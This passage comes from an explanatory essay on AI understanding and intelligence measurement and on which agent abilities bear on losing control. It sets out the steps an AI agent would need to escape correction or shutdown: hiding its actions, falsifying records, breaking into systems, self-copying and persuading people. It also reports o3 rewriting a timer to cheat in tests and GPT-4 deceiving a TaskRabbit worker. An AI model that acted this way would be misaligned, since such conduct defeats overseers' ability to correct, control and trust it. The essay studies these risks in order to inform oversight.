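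The seven models in the study of definitions date from early 2025 or before, and current models may make such mistakes less often. The study's objection to exams still applies to current models. Models and people make different mistakes, so a high exam score that would show understanding in a person may not show it in a model.

### Did Apple show that models can't think?

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that language models don't really reason. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle, made each kind harder step by step, and collected 25 answers to each version. They compared models that write out a long chain of reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that answer directly.

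On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest, both kinds scored zero. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list them all.

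In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. One puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain rules, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *The Illusion of Thinking* still counted it as a failure when models didn't solve it. Another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 32,767 moves with 15 discs, which is more than the models had room to write. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the moves instead, they wrote one that worked.

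The room to write doesn't explain why models already failed at around ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. Small slips might. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Its score would collapse even though its grasp of the method never changed. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the method made little difference, as one would expect if they failed mostly through slips. But slips don't explain why, as they also found, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the point where scores collapsed. Lawsen's comment suggests that the models had some awareness of how much they could write.

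The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, repetitive procedures, which matters to anyone who wants a model to run a payroll unsupervised. It is weak evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzles, and it doesn't show a permanent limit on language models.

### How much understanding is that?

These results don't contradict each other if a system can partly understand a subject. Beckmann and Queloz allow for this by distinguishing three levels of understanding, roughly concepts, connected facts and principles.

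Claude clearly has some concepts, such as a representation of France that it uses to answer different questions about the country. The study of definitions shows that such concepts can be incomplete, since GPT-4o could explain what a rhyme is but failed to produce one on that occasion.

Experiments also provide strong evidence that models connect facts and keep track of changes. Claude connects Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin, and the Othello model updates its internal representation of the board after every move. The orbit model could predict a planet's path in a solar system that was not in its training data.

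The evidence is most mixed on whether models learn principles. Nanda and another group of colleagues published a clear success in 2023. Their very small model learned to add hours on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised its training examples and failed on all other sums. After much more training on the same examples, it got nearly every sum right. The researchers looked inside the model and found that it now turned each number into an angle and added the angles, much like turning the hand of a clock. The orbit model never made an equivalent step to a general principle.

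Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding is somewhere between memorising and the clock method. It has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, but it applies this fact in many contexts. The feature it uses for this also helps it predict that volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960, came out in 1995, which it can calculate by adding 36 to 1959.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that, unlike people, models use several different mechanisms at once, such as Claude's two methods of adding numbers or its shortcut linking Dallas directly to Austin. This makes models hard to test. A right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and in an unusual case the model may rely on a mechanism that the tests never triggered.

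## Which abilities matter for keeping or losing control?

A system is hard to rank above or below a cat if it reasons better about France than about small numbers and writes software better than it could load a dishwasher. Both sides of the dispute still rank minds this way. LeCun's cat comparison puts language models below cats, and the simplest form of the gap argument puts a future AI as far above people as people are above gorillas.

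LeCun doubts that minds differ mainly in how general they are. "We don't have general intelligence at all," he said at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. His claims about cats and robots can be true even if cats and machines can't be ranked by overall intelligence.

### Can one number measure intelligence?

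The most ambitious attempt at a single scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Their formula scores an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them, such as a maze or a game of chess. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$.

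The formula adds up the agent's results in every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent beings expect simple patterns. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity. No short program can simulate a busy street, so an agent that does well mainly in simple worlds might still walk in front of a bus.

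The measure ranks some agents oddly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A tiny program scores higher. It records which action has brought the most reward in each situation and usually repeats that action. Deep Blue would still win every game of chess between them, so even an ideal general scale can't predict who will win a particular contest.

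Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the scores of some simple learning programs by running them in randomly generated environments. The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure $K$. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, some language ranks it almost at the top. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice to make little difference among reasonable languages.

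### Equal averages, unequal dangers

Suppose one system, the coder, succeeds at 90% of software tasks and 10% of physical ones. Another, the mover, does the reverse, and an all-rounder succeeds at half of each. All three average 50%. If software counts for 60% of the score, the coder gets 58% and the mover 42%. If physical tasks count for 60%, the mover gets 58% and the coder 42%.

Now suppose that each system tries to avoid shutdown. It might copy itself to another company's server, which is a software task, or hold a door shut against an engineer, which is a physical one. Some plans need both. If success at one task doesn't affect success at the other, the chances are:

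| System | Average | Copies itself | Holds the door | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 50% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Mover | 50% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| All-rounder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A company that knows only the average can't tell whether to spend its money on network security or on a stronger door.

### Is there a ladder of species?

The idea of a ladder of animals with people at the top goes back to Aristotle. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that psychologists still relied on it when they compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if each were a step towards the next. Cats share a common ancestor with monkeys and people, but their lines split some 90 million years ago and have been adapting to different lives ever since, so neither monkeys nor people descended from cats.

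Animals traditionally ranked low in intelligence can have remarkable abilities. Clark's nutcracker, an American bird, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, which most people could not do. Tests can also mislead. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, as Legg and Hutter note, so a rat that fails a visual test may only have bad eyesight. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that, after allowing for such factors, no experiment had shown one non-human vertebrate species to be more intelligent than another.

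Few of his colleagues went that far, and later evidence suggests that a scale can work among related animals. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues compared records of 62 primate species. Species that often used tools also tended to invent new behaviour, deceive one another and learn from one another, and a single factor accounted for about 65% of the differences between species.

Language models resemble one another too, and a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. But a scale that ranks similar minds may be useless for comparing very different ones, just as decathlon scores rank decathletes fairly but don't help us compare a decathlete with a horse.

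### What would an agent need to escape?

To avoid correction or shutdown, an agent would first have to notice that it was coming, perhaps by reading an email. It might then hide what it was doing, break into other computers, copy itself to one of them or get people to help. It might have to keep this up for days and recover from its own mistakes. If its overseers were careless, it could skip some of these steps. Whether it would have a reason to try depends on its goals and instructions.

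Cats are surprisingly good at the first step. Legg and Hutter mention a cat that has learned to hide at the first mention of the word "vet". After that the cat runs out of options:

| Ability | House cat | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that correction is coming | Often | Sometimes, and can recognise some tests |
| Hides what it is doing | Hides itself, usually under a bed | Can falsify records of its actions |
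| Breaks out | Through doors and windows | Through flaws in software |
| Copies itself | No | Manages many of the steps in tests |
| Gets people to help | Mostly with food | Can persuade them or hire them |
| Carries out a plan over days | No good evidence | Yes, but unreliably |

An agent could therefore be worse than a cat at nearly everything that cats do and still be much harder to keep in.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

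An escape would take many steps, so the length of the tasks agents can complete matters. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May the longest was about 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

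A 16-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the set has too few hard enough tasks. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer has to score them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

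The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR's own formula, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, shows how much this matters. The task length at which a model succeeds with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures make $\beta$ about 0.58. The same curve would then give about 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure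 one, and nobody should trust the curve that far out. But a model that often finishes an afternoon's work may still be unfit for a two-minute job that has to go right.

### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling it completely, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and an average of 22. Companies have released newer models since.

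The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company, though many companies are not well protected.

The Institute also tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines, such as buying computing time and getting hold of its own weights. In these simplified tests, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

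### Talking people round

An agent that can't get past a lock might persuade somebody to open it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the policies and could win up to £1,000.

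AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in a short time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21.

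Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. An engineer deciding whether to switch off an agent is also harder to persuade than a stranger with a mild opinion about policy, because she expects the agent to argue its case and can ask a colleague. But she may have to decide within minutes, before the agent's influence fades. A company could protect her cheaply by limiting how much an agent may write to the people who supervise it.

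### What agents still do badly

Agents are less dependable in real work than METR's time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied even more with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work may also need a lot of correction.

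In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. METR's estimates run to hours, partly because it times skilled people who are new to a task. Researchers inside a company know its code and would do the same work much faster.

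Agents also run out of useful ideas on long projects. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training more than 20 times faster. The best two models achieved further improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than people only on budgets of $3,300 or less.

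An unreliable agent's chance of escaping depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If somebody shuts the agent down after its first failure, its overall chance is 10%. If nobody notices its failures and it can make 20 independent attempts, its chance is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Good monitoring is therefore most useful while agents still make many mistakes. METR's tasks provide little evidence about how agents would do when one failure ends the attempt, because very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake.

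Agents also lack the ability to learn lasting lessons from experience. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said in May 2026 that learning from experience was still missing, The Decoder reported. An escaped agent would have only its notes to use against each new defence, while the security team hunting it would learn from every encounter. Agents can partly make up for this by sharing notes. On the message board that agents set up in July, a trick that one agent discovered was immediately available to all the others, whereas cats pass on their skills much more slowly.

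### Can a system be dangerous without understanding?

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 reported. He is very probably right, but escaping human control is much easier than controlling humanity. London's rats, for example, have escaped human control for centuries without ever controlling people. LeCun also said that AI only repeats what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a problem for his argument, because people control agents through software.

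Other people are reassured by the thought that language models don't understand anything. Whether this should reassure them depends on the kind of understanding the models lack. Many of a model's plans will fail if it lacks a good world model, but its plans may work just as well without conscious comprehension.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first possibility "competence without comprehension". One of his examples is a newly hatched cuckoo, which, while still blind, heaves the other eggs out of the nest and then gets all the food that its foster parents bring. It has no idea why this works. A chess program beats people without knowing that chess is a game or that it has an opponent.

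In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett worried less about machines taking over than about people overestimating how much machines understand and giving them too much authority. If a hospital lets a model set doses because it talks like a doctor, the model's lack of understanding may kill patients.

A poor world model can give people a way to win. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program found that KataGo often missed threats to a group of its own stones when they formed a closed loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. No top player had found it by playing normally. The attacking program found it through an enormous number of practice games. Developers can arrange such games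 with a model they still control, but not with one that has escaped.

The best defence of LeCun's view is that lasting control over the physical world may need abilities that AI lacks. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Somebody has to repair power lines after a storm, and robots can't yet do that sort of work dependably, so an AI that got rid of people, or lost their cooperation, would soon stop running.

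An AI could still get some physical work done without robots. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight, although researchers had helped it contact him. Software can also do physical damage directly. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The worm had no understanding of its own and relied on its programmers' expert knowledge of centrifuges. So although the lack of dependable robots is a good reason to doubt that present AI could rule without people, it does little to show that AI couldn't do serious harm.

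### Does knowing what people want mean wanting it?

Some people instead hope that a system will be safe once it understands us well enough. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that an AI brilliant enough to run the world would be unlikely to cause havoc by stupidly misunderstanding its instructions.

Cat owners know that being more intelligent than an animal does not guarantee control over it. In an experiment published in 2013, Atsuko Saito and Kazutaka Shinozuka played 20 cats recordings of strangers, and then of the owner, calling the cat's name. Most of the cats could tell their owner's voice from the others, but they showed it by moving their ears or turning their heads and hardly ever called back.

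METR found something similar in OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The model cheated in some tests, for example by rewriting the timer when its task was to make a program run faster. When METR asked it afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no all ten times. The agents that joined July's attack while calling it unethical also didn't act on everything they knew about what people wanted. Knowing what people want can even help someone harm them, as it helps a confidence trickster rob his victims.

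Older stories about AI feature machines that take an order too literally. Language models have made that kind of disaster less likely because they are better at understanding what people mean. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already judge the outcomes of actions about as well as most people, and that this solved part of a problem that researchers such as Yudkowsky had considered very hard. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care. The two disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant years earlier, but developers benefit either way because they can now describe what they want in ordinary language and reward a model for doing it.

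But rewards alone may not teach a model to care, just as they didn't teach the CoinRun agent to go for the coin. A model whose goal is for patients to recover and one whose only goal is high ratings will give the same careful medical advice as long as someone competent is rating it. Russell's machine in the off-switch game has the opposite problem, because its goal is what is best for people but it is uncertain what that is.
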